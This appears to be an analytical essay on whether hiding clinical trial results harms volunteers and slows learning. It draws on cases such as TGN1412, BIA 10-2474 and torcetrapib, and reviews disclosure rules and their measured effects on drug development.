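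The group still regarded hidden results as a problem. Europe had just set up a database of unexpected serious reactions in drug trials, but Science|Business' *New approaches needed to make sure Phase I trials are safe* reports that nobody could look up older trials stopped for safety reasons. The interim report called for industry and regulators to find ways to collect and share this information, to protect the public and prevent unnecessary duplication.

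Information-sharing was also central to the final report, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006). The report's 22 recommendations included an open database for adverse trial results. But in 2016, after a volunteer died in a French trial, the British Pharmacological Society's *Improve early access to data from catastrophic clinical trials* pointed out that European rules still treated data from early human experiments as commercially sensitive.

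TGN1412 comes closer than lorcainide to meeting all four conditions. An earlier result existed, TeGenero could not see it, and six men suffered severe harm. No one knows whether the company would have acted on the earlier result.

### How many trials go unreported

Two cases can't show how often this happens. Decullier and colleagues followed up every drug trial that 25 French ethics committees approved in 1994. They sent questionnaires to the investigators in 2001 and received usable answers about 444 trials, 140 of them in phase 1.

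Investigators had published 17% of the completed phase 1 trials, compared with 43% of the later-phase trials. They published trials that failed to confirm their expectations even less often. None of the twelve such trials in phase 1 reached a journal, compared with 21% in the later phases. Some of the unpublished trials had produced a conference abstract or an internal report, but internal reports do not help other companies.

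Decullier and colleagues asked investigators why results were missing, which most studies of missing trials don't do. For phase 1 trials, the main reason investigators gave was confidentiality, so secrecy does seem to explain much of the missing data at this stage. Hampton's article, by contrast, was missing because journals had rejected it. The figures are old, and Decullier and colleagues relied on what investigators told them without checking the journals. They suspect that the investigators who didn't reply had published even less.

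Later-stage trials of abandoned drugs are also hard to find. Hakala and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2015) compared registered trials of drugs that had reached the market with those of drugs whose development had stalled. They found published results for 75% of the first group and 37% of the second. A company with a molecule like H-12 would therefore miss most of the evidence it needs to avoid repeating earlier failures.

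These studies show that the first two conditions are often met, but they provide little evidence on the other two. Gibson, Brazzelli and colleagues (2010) come a little closer to addressing those in *A systematic review of clinical trials of pharmacological interventions*. They searched a register of stroke research and found 125 completed drug trials that were never published in full, involving at least 16,058 patients.

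Those 125 trials tested 89 different treatments, so at most 36 of them could have repeated an earlier unpublished trial of the same treatment. Many of the 36 were probably successive trials by one company, which could read its own results. All but 15 of the 125 appeared in conference abstracts, so outsiders could also have found some trace of most of them. Of the 100 trials with results that Gibson and colleagues could classify, seven pointed to harm. The study is strong evidence of waste, but it doesn't identify any patient who would have been saved if a hidden result had been published.

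### Trials that doctors repeated although the results were public

The largest count of harm from duplicate trials comes from research on statins, where the evidence was already public. Large published trials had shown that these cholesterol-lowering drugs prevent heart attacks and deaths in people with coronary artery disease, and treatment guidelines recommended them. In the *BMJ* in 2021, Jia and colleagues counted more than 2,000 later trials in mainland China, published between 2008 and 2019, that still compared patients on statins with patients who did not receive them.

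About 100,000 patients in these trials went without statins. Jia and colleagues estimated that this caused roughly 3,500 additional heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiac events, including more than 550 deaths. That is about 15 times as many deaths as encainide and flecainide caused in CAST.

More disclosure would not have stopped the doctors from running the trials, because they could already have read the evidence in any cardiology textbook. Some of them may have run the trials because hospitals often expected publications from anyone who wanted a promotion.

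Drug companies have much better reasons than the doctors who repeat statin trials to read about failures, so it would be wrong to conclude that companies would ignore disclosed results too. A doctor who repeats a statin trial gets an article out of it, but a company that repeats H-12's failure loses the tens of millions of dollars it spent on the trial and may be sued by the volunteers.

### How much harm secrecy explains

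The harm traceable to secrecy in the published evidence is small. The six men in London are the most plausible victims of a missing result, but even without it they might have been safe if the doctors had waited between doses. The 37 deaths in CAST probably don't count, because that trial would still have been needed if the lorcainide result had been published. In both cases the missing result was unpublished rather than confidential, so neither is an example of one company harming volunteers because a regulator kept another company's file secret.

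Phase 1 trials also injure few people in total. Decullier and colleagues cite a count of 15,386 participants over two years, of whom 0.2%, or about 31 people, had a severe reaction related to the drug. If publishing hidden results could have prevented a third of those reactions, which seems generous, about ten people would have benefited. Later trials involve more patients, who are sicker and take the drugs for longer, so hidden failures could do more harm there, though nobody has a comparable figure for them.

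But the published evidence is a poor guide to how often confidentiality leads to injury. The lorcainide results became public because Hampton's team decided to publish them after 13 years, and the earlier antibody experiment became known after a disaster. Outsiders can't compare two companies' confidential files, so critics are least able to find the cases that would best support their argument.

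The FDA could look for repeated harmful trials by starting with trials that sponsors stopped because of injuries, searching its files for later trials of similar molecules, and counting how often the same injury happened again. It could publish that count without naming a drug or company, so competitors would learn nothing they could use. Until a regulator does this, critics who say that secrecy often injures volunteers and sponsors who say that it rarely does are both guessing.

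## What hidden trials would have shown about how drugs work

Secrecy would keep chemists from learning how failed drugs act on the body even if no company repeated another's harmful trial. A single trial rarely shows why a drug failed, so researchers usually have to compare it with trials of other molecules. Those results often belong to other companies.

### Comparing three drugs

Apart from chance, a drug can fail for three main reasons. It may block the wrong target, which harms patients or doesn't help them. Patients may have received the wrong dose. Or the molecule may have an off-target effect.

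Suppose 15 of 300 patients on H-12 develop abnormal heart tracings, and nobody on placebo does. If H-12 causes this by blocking the histamine receptor, every drug that blocks this receptor is suspect. If some other part of the molecule is the cause, a hay-fever drug with a different structure may be safe. H-12's maker can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

Another company has a hay-fever drug, K-7, that blocks the histamine receptor just as completely but has a different shape. None of the 300 patients given K-7 has an abnormal heart tracing. If blocking the receptor disturbed the heart in 5% of patients, about 15 of the 300 should have had abnormal tracings, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in five million. So blocking the receptor is not the cause of the heart problem.

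A third company's nausea drug doesn't act on the histamine receptor but has the same heart-blocking part as H-12. Twelve of the 300 patients taking it have abnormal tracings. Anyone who can see all three results will suspect the part that the nausea drug shares with H-12.

| Explanation for H-12's heart problem | With H-12's result alone | With all three results |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the histamine receptor disturbs the heart | Possible | Ruled out by K-7 |
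| Part of the molecule acts on something else | Possible | Likely, because the nausea drug has the same part and the same effect |
| The dose was higher than hay fever required | Possible | Still possible |

Under full secrecy, each company sees only its own result. The maker of the nausea drug may wrongly blame its own target and give up on a good idea. H-12's maker may abandon antihistamines, although K-7 shows they can be safe.

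To settle the question of dose, researchers need H-12's results at several doses and the share of receptors each dose blocked. A table of side effects does not contain these pharmacodynamic data. If 10 mg blocks nearly all the receptors and the heart trouble starts at 40 mg, a lower dose might be safe and still work. The same measurement can help explain why a harmless drug doesn't work. If H-12 blocked nearly every receptor and people kept sneezing, histamine was the wrong target, but if it blocked only a fifth of them, the dose was probably too low.

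### BIA 10-2474

In July 2015 a French contractor, Biotrial, began giving healthy volunteers in Rennes a new drug, BIA 10-2474. The Portuguese company Bial owned the drug and hoped to use it mainly for nerve pain. It blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, which the body makes and which acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. Companies had already worked on more than ten FAAH inhibitors and dropped many of them for lack of benefit, according to ANSM's *Rapport du Comité Scientifique Spécialisé Temporaire (CSST) « Inhibiteurs de la FAAH »* (2016). ANSM, the French drug regulator, appointed the committee of twelve experts after the trial went wrong.

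Volunteers took single doses of up to 100 mg, and then groups of six took the drug daily for ten days at 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 mg, all without serious harm. The 50 mg group started on 6 January 2016. On the evening of the fifth day one man went to hospital, and the next morning Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose before his scan results were available. He died, and four of the others had neurological symptoms. Two of those four still had problems with memory and coordination when they left hospital.

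#### What outsiders could see

Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that ANSM published a chronology of the trial two weeks after the news broke. But Bial opposed publishing its laboratory and animal studies, according to Pink Sheet's *French Trial Tragedy*. The Independent repeated a report in *Le Figaro* that several dogs had died in earlier tests. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that *Le Figaro* had also obtained a confidential ANSM report, which said that one volunteer on 10 mg had had a headache for 29 hours and another on 20 mg had had one for 49 hours. The expert committee, however, reported no severe symptoms in the groups that took repeated lower doses. Most of the symptoms it listed were cardiovascular, any headaches were mild, and two volunteers on 10 mg had twice had blurred vision for ten to thirty minutes. The committee described the injuries as if something had suddenly given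 way at a precise threshold, but headaches that long at lower doses make the threshold look a little less sudden.

The committee's own report, published in April 2016, gave outsiders much more information, including the doses, the animal results and the drug's effect on FAAH. It also criticised the brochure Bial had written for the trial's doctors. In one pain test on mice, BIA 10-2474 had reduced signs of pain by 41% at its highest dose and the established drug gabapentin had reduced them by 76%, but Bial's graph of the test left out gabapentin.

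#### Why the committee suspected the molecule

The committee could make much the same comparison as in the H-12 and K-7 example, because other companies had tested drugs with the same target. Some of those drugs also blocked FAAH completely and for a long time, and none had caused this kind of brain damage in people.

The doses in Rennes also suggested that the drug did harm by acting on something other than FAAH. BIA 10-2474 blocked nearly all FAAH activity at 5 mg, so volunteers who took 20 mg a day for ten days had almost no working FAAH, and they were not seriously harmed. At 50 mg there was hardly any FAAH left to block, so the extra drug could only act on something else. ANSM's committee thought it nearly certain that the cause lay outside the system on which anandamide acts.

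Bial's documents also gave a reason to suspect this molecule in particular. They indicated that BIA 10-2474 began to block other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration needed to block FAAH. For Pfizer's FAAH inhibitor PF-04457845, the ratio was about 14,000. FAAH belongs to a family of about 300 enzymes, the serine hydrolases, and Bial had checked its drug against only three of the others.

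#### The academic test

A group led from Leiden University in the Netherlands ran the missing tests and published the results in June 2017 in *Activity-based protein profiling reveals off-target proteins of the FAAH inhibitor BIA 10-2474* (van Esbroeck, Janssen and colleagues). Two laboratories made the compound independently. Its structure was public, and the group cites a 2010 patent.

Researchers treated human cells with BIA 10-2474 and then added a chemical probe that sticks to working serine hydrolases. The probe can't attach to an enzyme the drug has blocked, so they could identify the blocked enzymes by finding which ones the probe missed. They checked about 60 enzymes this way and tested Pfizer's drug by the same method. At a low concentration, both drugs acted mainly on FAAH. At 50 and 250 times that concentration, Pfizer's drug had one other major target, a close relative of FAAH,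 while BIA 10-2474 blocked several more enzymes, many of which help to process fats.

Van Esbroeck and colleagues then gave both drugs to human nerve cells, each at about 20 times the highest concentration measured in volunteers' blood. BIA 10-2474 changed the levels of 54 of the 161 fats they measured. Pfizer's drug changed fewer, and mostly those that FAAH normally breaks down. The group had to rely on a talk at a conference in Ghent for the blood concentration in the Rennes trial.

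They did not claim to have found the cause of death. One of the blocked enzymes, PNPLA6, has a known link to nerve damage from certain poisons, but the drug blocked it only weakly, and 20 times the volunteers' blood concentration is a lot. The experiment shows that the molecule has off-target effects that could plausibly injure the brain, but nobody has shown that they did.

Bial's confidential file did not contain this answer, because Bial had never run the tests. But a pharmacologist who read the file before the trial could have noticed that they were missing. The regulator did have the file and approved the trial. Biotrial could also have prevented the injuries by lowering the planned doses once it was clear from its own data how little of the drug was needed to block FAAH.

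Secrecy mattered more for what people could learn afterwards. In 2016 several companies were developing other FAAH inhibitors, and *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* names five of the most advanced. The companies' volunteers needed to know whether the danger came from blocking FAAH. The animal studies were eventually published. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* cites a later review of them, which described deaths among animals during dose-finding, and weakness and unsteadiness even below toxic doses. ANSM's committee had seen nothing in the animal studies that should have stopped the trial, though it noted that animals had tolerated this drug clearly less well than other FAAH inhibitors.

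Trials of those other inhibitors have since supported the committee. Pfizer's PF-04457845 and two others, JNJ-42165279 and ASP3652, were safe and well tolerated, according to *Alcohol-Endocannabinoid Interactions*. They did little for pain, but Pfizer's drug reduced withdrawal symptoms in people dependent on cannabis, and the other two seemed to ease social anxiety. So FAAH looks like a safe target but a poor one for pain. Pfizer had published a pain trial in 2012, three years before the Rennes trial began, so Bial could have read some of the evidence against its plan.

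### Torcetrapib

The drug torcetrapib failed publicly. Pfizer designed it to block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL particles ("good" cholesterol) to LDL particles ("bad" cholesterol). People born with little working CETP have high HDL, and several studies had found less heart disease among them.

Pfizer's main trial, ILLUMINATE, randomly assigned 15,067 patients to the statin atorvastatin alone or with torcetrapib. With torcetrapib, HDL rose by 72% and LDL fell by nearly 25%, according to *Unravelling HDL*, but cardiovascular events were 25% more frequent. Pfizer stopped the trial on 2 December 2006 on the advice of its data monitoring committee. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* puts the increase in deaths at 0.4 percentage points, or about 30 extra deaths among the roughly 7,500 patients on the drug. The investigators published the results in 2007.

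Other companies developing CETP inhibitors had to decide whether blocking CETP had killed those patients. One clue was that torcetrapib had raised systolic blood pressure by 2.8 mm Hg in an earlier trial of 900 patients, according to *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*. It also raised blood pressure in rats, which have no CETP, so that effect had to come from something else. Further studies found that torcetrapib acted on the hormone system that makes the body retain salt. *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* explains that because this effect did not depend on CETP, other drugs in the class would not necessarily share it, and trials of them continued.

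*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that an off-target effect could not explain the whole failure. If high HDL and low LDL were as protective as researchers believed, torcetrapib should have prevented most of the deaths. The off-target effect would have had to cancel that entire benefit and then add a quarter more deaths. The article estimates that it would have had to raise mortality by about 125%, which seems far too much for a small rise in blood pressure to cause.

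This objection distinguishes why torcetrapib killed people from why it didn't help them. Researchers could not answer both questions from torcetrapib's results alone, but they could with results from three more drugs.

| Drug and main trial | Patients | Rise in HDL | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, ILLUMINATE | 15,067 | 72% | More cardiovascular events and deaths (2006) |
| Dalcetrapib, dal-OUTCOMES | 15,871 | 31–40% | No benefit (2012) |
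| Evacetrapib, ACCELERATE | 12,092 | About 130% | No benefit (2015) |
| Anacetrapib, REVEAL | 30,449 | About 100% | 9% fewer major coronary events (2017) |

None of the three later drugs increased deaths in trials that together included more than 58,000 patients. Torcetrapib therefore very likely increased deaths through another effect of the molecule, not by blocking CETP. *Beyond Body Weight* also takes this view, and attributes the deaths to changes in blood pressure, salts and the hormone aldosterone.

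But the objection was right about the missing benefit. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL, and patients did no better. Anacetrapib helped a little, about as much as expected from its effect on LDL and similar particles. Raising HDL by blocking CETP does not seem to protect the heart. By 2021 a fifth drug, obicetrapib, was about to enter large trials, and *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* asked whether the class should aim to lower LDL instead.

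Patients in the later trials benefited from the published failure of torcetrapib because researchers knew which harms to look for. Merck first gave anacetrapib or a placebo to 1,623 patients and found none of torcetrapib's off-target effects, according to *HDL, Atherosclerosis, and Emerging Therapies*. It started the trial of 30,449 patients only after this result. If Pfizer had revealed only that patients had died, Merck might have abandoned a safe drug, or tested it without knowing which harms to check for.

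The research was still expensive, even with the results published. About 28,000 people joined the trials of dalcetrapib and evacetrapib, which showed no benefit, and none of the four drugs in the table went on sale. If the results had been secret, the deaths among people taking torcetrapib might have led companies to give up on CETP as a target for the wrong reason, though they would have saved a great deal of money.

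### Information as the main product of drug trials

*Why clinical translation cannot succeed without failure* (London and Kimmelman, 2015) argues that the most valuable product of drug development is information about diseases and how drugs act on them. About 90% of drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. London and Kimmelman think much of this failure is unavoidable and some of it useful, though many people in the industry regard it as waste.

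One of their reasons is that small trials produce many false positives. Companies keep early trials small so that they can try many ideas cheaply. If 10 of 100 new molecules work, early trials might correctly pick out 8 of the 10 and also, by chance, 18 of the other 90. Even if nobody makes a mistake, 18 of the 26 drugs that go on to larger trials will then fail.

Failed trials also help doctors use the drugs that succeed. A doctor needs to know the right dose, how often to give it, and which patients it will harm. Researchers often find those limits only by exceeding them. If H-12 works at 10 mg and disturbs the heart at 40 mg, the result of the failed 40 mg trial is part of what doctors need to know to use the drug. *Ethics of Early Clinical Trials of Bio-Artificial Organs* describes a lecture in which Kimmelman said that all drugs are "born guilty", as poisons, and that researchers have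 to learn how to turn them into treatments.

Knowing how a drug works also matters when no trial covers a patient's case. London and Kimmelman report that about a third of cancer prescriptions are for uses the regulator has not approved. Doctors who write these prescriptions rely partly on theories of how tumours grow and how drugs affect them. If a company does not publish trials that contradict a theory, doctors may keep treating patients based on it.

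Much of this information never reaches other researchers. Trials of failed drugs often go unreported. London and Kimmelman also cite a study of cancer trials that had measured a drug's effects in tumour tissue (its pharmacodynamics), which found that fewer than 40% of these analyses had been published in full. These measurements could have shown whether a drug failed because it never reached its target or because the target didn't matter.

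Competition is one reason companies keep such results to themselves, according to London and Kimmelman. Companies also worry that a negative result will complicate what they tell investors, or reduce sales of a drug that doctors prescribe for unapproved uses. But some of these results would be hard to publish even if nobody wanted to hide them. Stein (2008), in *Archives of Drug Information*, points out that journals have little interest in a routine study of a compound that has only a code number and will probably be dropped. He was introducing a new journal that would accept such studies, along with animal toxicity results and negative trials.

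London and Kimmelman suggest that lawmakers could reward companies that publish by granting them a longer period of data exclusivity. But this would give companies no reason to publish their trials of abandoned drugs, which are the failures London and Kimmelman most want to see.

### Trials that are too small or poorly measured

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that we can learn much from most failed trials. ILLUMINATE had 15,067 patients, and the injuries in Rennes were so severe and so similar that six people were enough to learn from. An ordinary failure, where the drug does somewhat worse than hoped in 80 patients and the company stops developing it, is harder to interpret.

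*The Translational Value of Preclinical Research* lists many reasons a promising drug can fail in people. The animal model may have resembled the human disease too little, doctors may have given the drug too late, too little of it may have reached the tissue, or the researchers may have measured the wrong outcome. Companies also stop developing drugs for commercial reasons. Even large trials may not show why a drug failed. In the BEACON trial, bardoxolone improved a standard measure of kidney function but caused more heart failure, and *Advanced Therapies for Diabetic Kidney Disease* warns that such results cannot identify a single mechanism of failure.

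London and Kimmelman concede that a trial with a fatal design flaw, or one that recruits too few patients, is simply a failure. They also acknowledge that many researchers see negative trials as uninformative and cite them less often than positive ones.

A trial too small to be useful by itself may be useful in combination with others. Suppose K-7's maker had tested it on only 20 people and seen no abnormal tracings. If blocking the histamine receptor disturbed the heart in 5% of patients, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing none among 20, so the trial would prove almost nothing. If fifteen companies had each tested a different antihistamine on 20 people and seen no abnormal tracings, the combined results from 300 people would show that blocking the receptor does not disturb the heart as convincingly as K-7's larger trial did. Researchers can combine the results only if they can see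 them and the companies all recorded heart tracings in a similar way.

The objection is strongest against trials in which nobody measured what the drug did to its target. If H-12 did not relieve hay fever and nobody knows how much of the receptor it blocked, the file won't show whether histamine was the wrong target. Publishing everything would therefore recover less knowledge than the number of hidden trials suggests. The most useful files to publish would be those with measurements at several doses, and those for drugs that share a target or chemical structure with others in development.

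### Discoveries that nobody made

Researchers can count unpublished trials and missing pharmacodynamic analyses, but nobody can measure how much knowledge was lost as a result. That would require knowing who would have read each file, what they would have noticed, and whether someone would have found the same thing another way.

Van Esbroeck and colleagues found another way, but it took them 17 months and they had to make the drug themselves. They had a strong reason to try, because a volunteer had died and newspapers around the world had covered the case. Few laboratories would go to that trouble for a drug that a company quietly dropped after phase 2. For instance, the file on Schering's abandoned asthma drug held a clue to a possible new treatment, which the company was already following up. University researchers might have done more with the clue, or they might have done nothing with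 it.

A regulator could get a partial answer by releasing a random sample of old files and counting the later articles and patents that cite them. The count would miss cases where a chemist reads about H-12 and drops a similar molecule without writing about it.

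## Whether disclosure rules work and what they cost innovation

Several governments require sponsors to publish trial results, and the United States tightened its rule in January 2017. So researchers can check whether sponsors obey these rules, and whether companies develop drugs differently once they expect to read about each other's failures.

### What the rules require

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 required sponsors to post summary results on ClinicalTrials.gov, but it exempted trials of drugs that the FDA never approved, so a company could abandon H-12 after phase 2 and post nothing. The Final Rule, a regulation that took effect on 18 January 2017, removed that exemption. Sponsors must now post the results, protocol and statistical analysis plan for trials from phase 2 onwards, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. They normally have one year from the trial's completion, or up to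 three if they certify that they are still seeking approval.

| Rule | What it makes public | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US Final Rule (2017) | Summary tables, protocol and analysis plan, from phase 2 onwards | Phase 1 results, study reports |
| EU Clinical Trials Regulation (all ongoing trials since January 2025) | A technical and a plain-language summary, normally within a year of the trial's end, and the study report once an application to sell the drug ends | Study reports on drugs whose makers never apply to sell them |
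| European Medicines Agency (EMA) publication policy | Study reports from applications to the agency, including refused and withdrawn ones | Patient-level data, drugs dropped before an application |
| Health Canada (2019) | Study reports from applications it has decided, including refusals | Patient-level data, drugs dropped before an application |
| UK regulations (April 2026) | Registration, and a summary of results within a year of the trial's end | Study reports |

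The UK regulations also make sponsors offer participants the results in a form they can understand, which meets part of the argument from consent.

None of the five rules would make H-12's study reports public, because its maker abandoned the drug before applying to sell it. The American, European and British rules would at least require a summary of its phase 2 results, though probably without the pharmacodynamic data a rival would need to understand the heart problem.

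Canada deals with commercial confidentiality more directly than the United States. Under its regulations, most clinical data in an application stop being confidential business information once Health Canada decides on the application. A company in Schering's position could not keep these data secret by describing how a competitor might use them.

The EMA suspended most publication of clinical trial data in December 2018, as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam, and resumed only in September 2023. Buck (2024), in *Improving FDA Transparency for Public Health*, therefore overstates the agency's record when he writes that it has given access to safety and efficacy data on all drugs since 2016, including rejected ones. He adds that the policy has not systematically put companies at a disadvantage, but he cites no study. Companies keep applying to the EMA, but this doesn't show that publication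 does them no harm, because few would give up the European market to avoid it.

### Whether sponsors comply

American sponsors often missed the deadline for posting results in the first years of the Final Rule. Buck cites a 2020 study of 4,209 trials in which sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722, or 41%. According to Fagan, in *The Governance of Clinical Trial Data*, the same study found that 63.8% of the trials had reported results, whether on time or late.

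The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day for reporting trial results late, so a year's delay could cost $3.65 million. But the agency took no formal action until 2021, and by August 2024 it had issued five notices of noncompliance. In one study, nearly 2,500 trials had missed the reporting deadline.

Fagan thinks fines would work on large companies, which hide results for commercial advantage and have lawyers who track their legal risks. He doubts they would work on small academic trials, where the grant has run out and the staff have left. Preparing a results entry takes about 40 hours and costs roughly $5,000, which covers a medical writer at $60 to $80 an hour and about $2,200 in administrative fees. He proposes paying investigators $3,000 to $5,000 for each complete entry, funded by charging insurers, drug companies and other heavy users for a machine-readable version of the data.

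However, reporting by universities and other non-industry sponsors rose sharply after 2017, even though nobody has ever paid a fine for failing to report. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* (Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of these sponsors' phase 2 trials with reported results two years after completion rose from about 20% to about 60%. The Final Rule may not be the only cause. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, began requiring results from the trials it pays for on the day the rule took effect, and it can withhold grants from researchers who don't comply. Universities that ignored the threat of fines may still have reported results to protect their grants.

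Industry started from a higher level. The share of its phase 2 trials with results reported two years after completion rose from 68% for trials completed in 2010–2016 to 78% for those completed in 2017–2019. Most of the improvement came from unsuccessful trials, which Cunningham and colleagues defined as those that had a negative or inconclusive result or stopped early. Companies reported 60% of these trials before the rule and 75% after it, while reporting of successful trials rose from 85% to 92%. Many of these results appeared just as the one-year deadline arrived, which is good evidence that the rule caused companies to release them.

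The 78% is much higher than Buck's 41% partly because the two studies counted different things. Buck's figure covers all kinds of sponsor and only results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year. Cunningham and colleagues looked only at companies, allowed two years, and used a commercial database of when results became public, which probably includes announcements made elsewhere. Rivals could learn from a press release that H-12 "did not meet its primary endpoint", but that wouldn't help a chemist find out why the drug had failed.

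Results are still missing most often for early trials and abandoned drugs. Only about 21% of the phase 1 trials in the database had reported results, because no American rule requires phase 1 results to be reported. Across all phases, companies had reported results for an average of 59% of a drug's trials if it reached the market, and 23% if it did not.

Nobody can yet say whether the British rules work. They took effect on 28 April 2026, and the sponsor of a trial that ended that day has until April 2027 to publish a summary. In the European Union, each member state sets its own penalties, so a sponsor's risk may depend on where it ran the trial.

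### What the rejection letters have added

Companies' press releases have been a poor substitute for the FDA's complete response letters, which give its reasons for refusing to approve a drug. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the press releases that followed. The letters listed 687 reasons, and the companies mentioned 93 of them, about 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

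In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 complete response letters, but it had already published most of them elsewhere, and all of them concerned drugs it later approved, according to *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025). The larger change came that September, when the FDA began to include letters about drugs it still had not approved. By about May 2026 the collection had grown to nearly 350 letters, according to BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks*. If the industry petitioners were right that 127 letters concerned unapproved applications, those were more than a third of the total.

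The FDA redacted many of the rejection letters heavily, but companies still complained that it had left in too much. In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling, acting for an unnamed drug company, petitioned the agency to stop publishing the letters, or at least to warn each company first and give it ten days to object, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters*.

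The petition argued that a letter gives competitors a "roadmap" for avoiding the mistakes that made the first application fail. *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?*, a post by the blogger learninghealthadam, points out that the FDA had offered much the same argument in favour of publication. Both sides agree that the letters would help other companies, but the petitioner treats this as the legal reason to withhold them. The post also notes that the "trial and error" the petition wants each company to pay for on its own consists largely of experiments on volunteers.

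The letters are probably less useful to a pharmacologist than either side implies. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies found that more than half of the rejections involved manufacturing problems. Knowing about those problems would help a company planning its own application, but they reveal little about how a drug acts on the body. A drug like H-12 also has no letter, because its maker never filed a new drug application (NDA).

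Investors have benefited more clearly. One analyst told BioSpace about a company that had said the FDA's reasons were unclear. When the FDA published its letters, she could see that the agency had been clear and consistent throughout. If companies now describe their rejections more honestly because someone can check, the letters may also help people who never read them.

Liu reported that the releases still appeared to be on hold in November 2026. Their legal basis is weak. BioSpace's *FDA's radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* quotes Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, as saying that publishing some of the letters is "just not legal" under the agency's current regulations. In April 2026 the FDA asked Congress for explicit power to release the letters' contents. A lawyer who follows the agency warned that its proposed rule change might settle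 whether the FDA can reveal an application but not how much of the letter it can publish.

Staff time is another obstacle. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, said he dropped the idea of publishing the letters because redacting them would take too many people. The Department of Health and Human Services is now testing software that redacts documents. In one trial it processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions, according to MeriTalk's *HHS Launches Searchable Records Portal, Tests AI for FOIA Reviews*. The department reported an error rate below 5%, and analysts still have to approve each redaction. Missing a trade secret in even a few letters could lead to legal challenges again, so the software will save time only if analysts can check its redactions much faster than they could make them.

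### How companies responded to the Final Rule

According to the free-riding argument, companies will invest less if rivals can read their results. With disclosure, a company could also slow down because it expects to read its rivals' results.

Suppose a company has an antihistamine ready for a $40 million phase 2 trial while H-12 is still in phase 2. The company can start now or wait a year for H-12's results. It thinks there is an even chance they will show that the approach is hopeless. Waiting saves $40 million if they do and loses a year of sales if they don't, so the company should wait if the lost year would cost it less than $40 million. But if H-12's maker is going to keep its results secret, the company has nothing to wait for and will start now.

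In work presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Economic Association, Cunningham and colleagues tested whether companies behave like this. They used two commercial databases of industry trials active between 2010 and 2019, including about 12,700 in phase 2. For 1,294 phase 2 cancer trials, they also used ClinicalTrials.gov to reconstruct how many sites (hospitals and clinics) were taking part each month. Opening another site costs money and speeds up enrollment, so the number of sites shows how much effort a company is putting into finishing a trial quickly.

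Drug development slowed after the rule:

| Measure | Before 2017 | From 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of an industry phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial of the same drug within a year | Almost 70% | Under 50% |
| Active sites in a cancer trial after two years | About 8 | Under 4 |

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the rule was responsible, because other things changed too. An international guideline on running trials came into force at about the same time, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that its changes were too minor to matter. The COVID-19 pandemic is a more serious problem for the median, since many trials that began in 2018 or 2019 were still running when hospitals closed to research. But the pandemic can't explain everything, because trials that began in 2017 were already less likely to finish within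 their first year, and the analysis of cancer sites uses only data from before 2020.

The slowdown began slightly before the new rule took effect in January 2017, but the rule may still explain it. Phase 2 trials that started in 2016 finished at about 71% of the rate of those that started in 2010, and trials that started in 2017 at about 52%. A typical phase 2 trial lasted nearly two years, so most that started in 2016 would end after January 2017 and fall under the rule. Companies had also known since 2014 that it was coming.

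#### Universities as a comparison

Trials run by universities and other non-industry sponsors offer a partial check on whether paperwork caused the slowdown. They came under the same reporting requirements and reported far more results than before, but slowed little or not at all. If paperwork had delayed trials, it should have delayed these too. University researchers also have less reason to wait for a competitor to spend money first.

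But universities differ from companies in other ways. If drug companies had started running more complicated trials around 2017, or competing for the same cancer patients, their trials would have slowed and university trials might not have.

#### Trials with news on the way

The best evidence comes from comparing drugs. If companies are waiting to learn from each other's results, they should slow down most when other companies have finished but not yet reported trials of drugs with the same mechanism. This effect should be stronger after 2017, when companies could expect to see those results soon.

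Cunningham and colleagues found this pattern in the cancer trials. In an average month, a trial had a 1.8% chance of finishing. They estimate that doubling the number of related trials with results pending lowered that chance by about 0.4 percentage points more after the rule than before it. The same doubling also reduced the number of active or recruiting sites, which averaged 13, by about one more after the rule than before it.

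A crowded field could produce some of the same pattern. If ten companies are testing similar cancer drugs, many results will be pending, but the companies will also struggle to find enough patients. Cunningham and colleagues tried to separate the effect of crowding from that of waiting for results by accounting for the numbers of related trials that had started and finished. The estimate remained statistically significant in five of six versions of the analysis. Waiting is therefore a plausible explanation for part of the slowdown, though this check covered only cancer trials.

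The companies may also have wanted to delay disclosing their own results. The one-year deadline runs from the date a trial is completed, so a company that expects a bad result can put off disclosing it by finishing slowly. Cunningham and colleagues checked whether companies had only changed the recorded dates. If so, the gap between the recorded end of phase 2 and the start of phase 3 should have shrunk, and it didn't. But this check can't rule out that companies actually finished late so they could report late. Such delay would benefit no one else, and a deadline that ran from the start of a trial might prevent it.

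#### What companies learn from each other's results

Waiting makes sense only if one drug's result says something about another's. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their model that a drug's effectiveness has two parts, one shared by every drug with the same mechanism and one peculiar to the molecule:

effectiveness of a drug = shared part + its own part

A company learns about the sum from its own trial, and another company's result helps it estimate the shared part. In the model, a company runs fewer sites when more related results are pending, and cuts back further when it is more likely to see those results. The economists set the model's numbers to match real trials, so the model shows that the explanation is coherent but does not test it independently.

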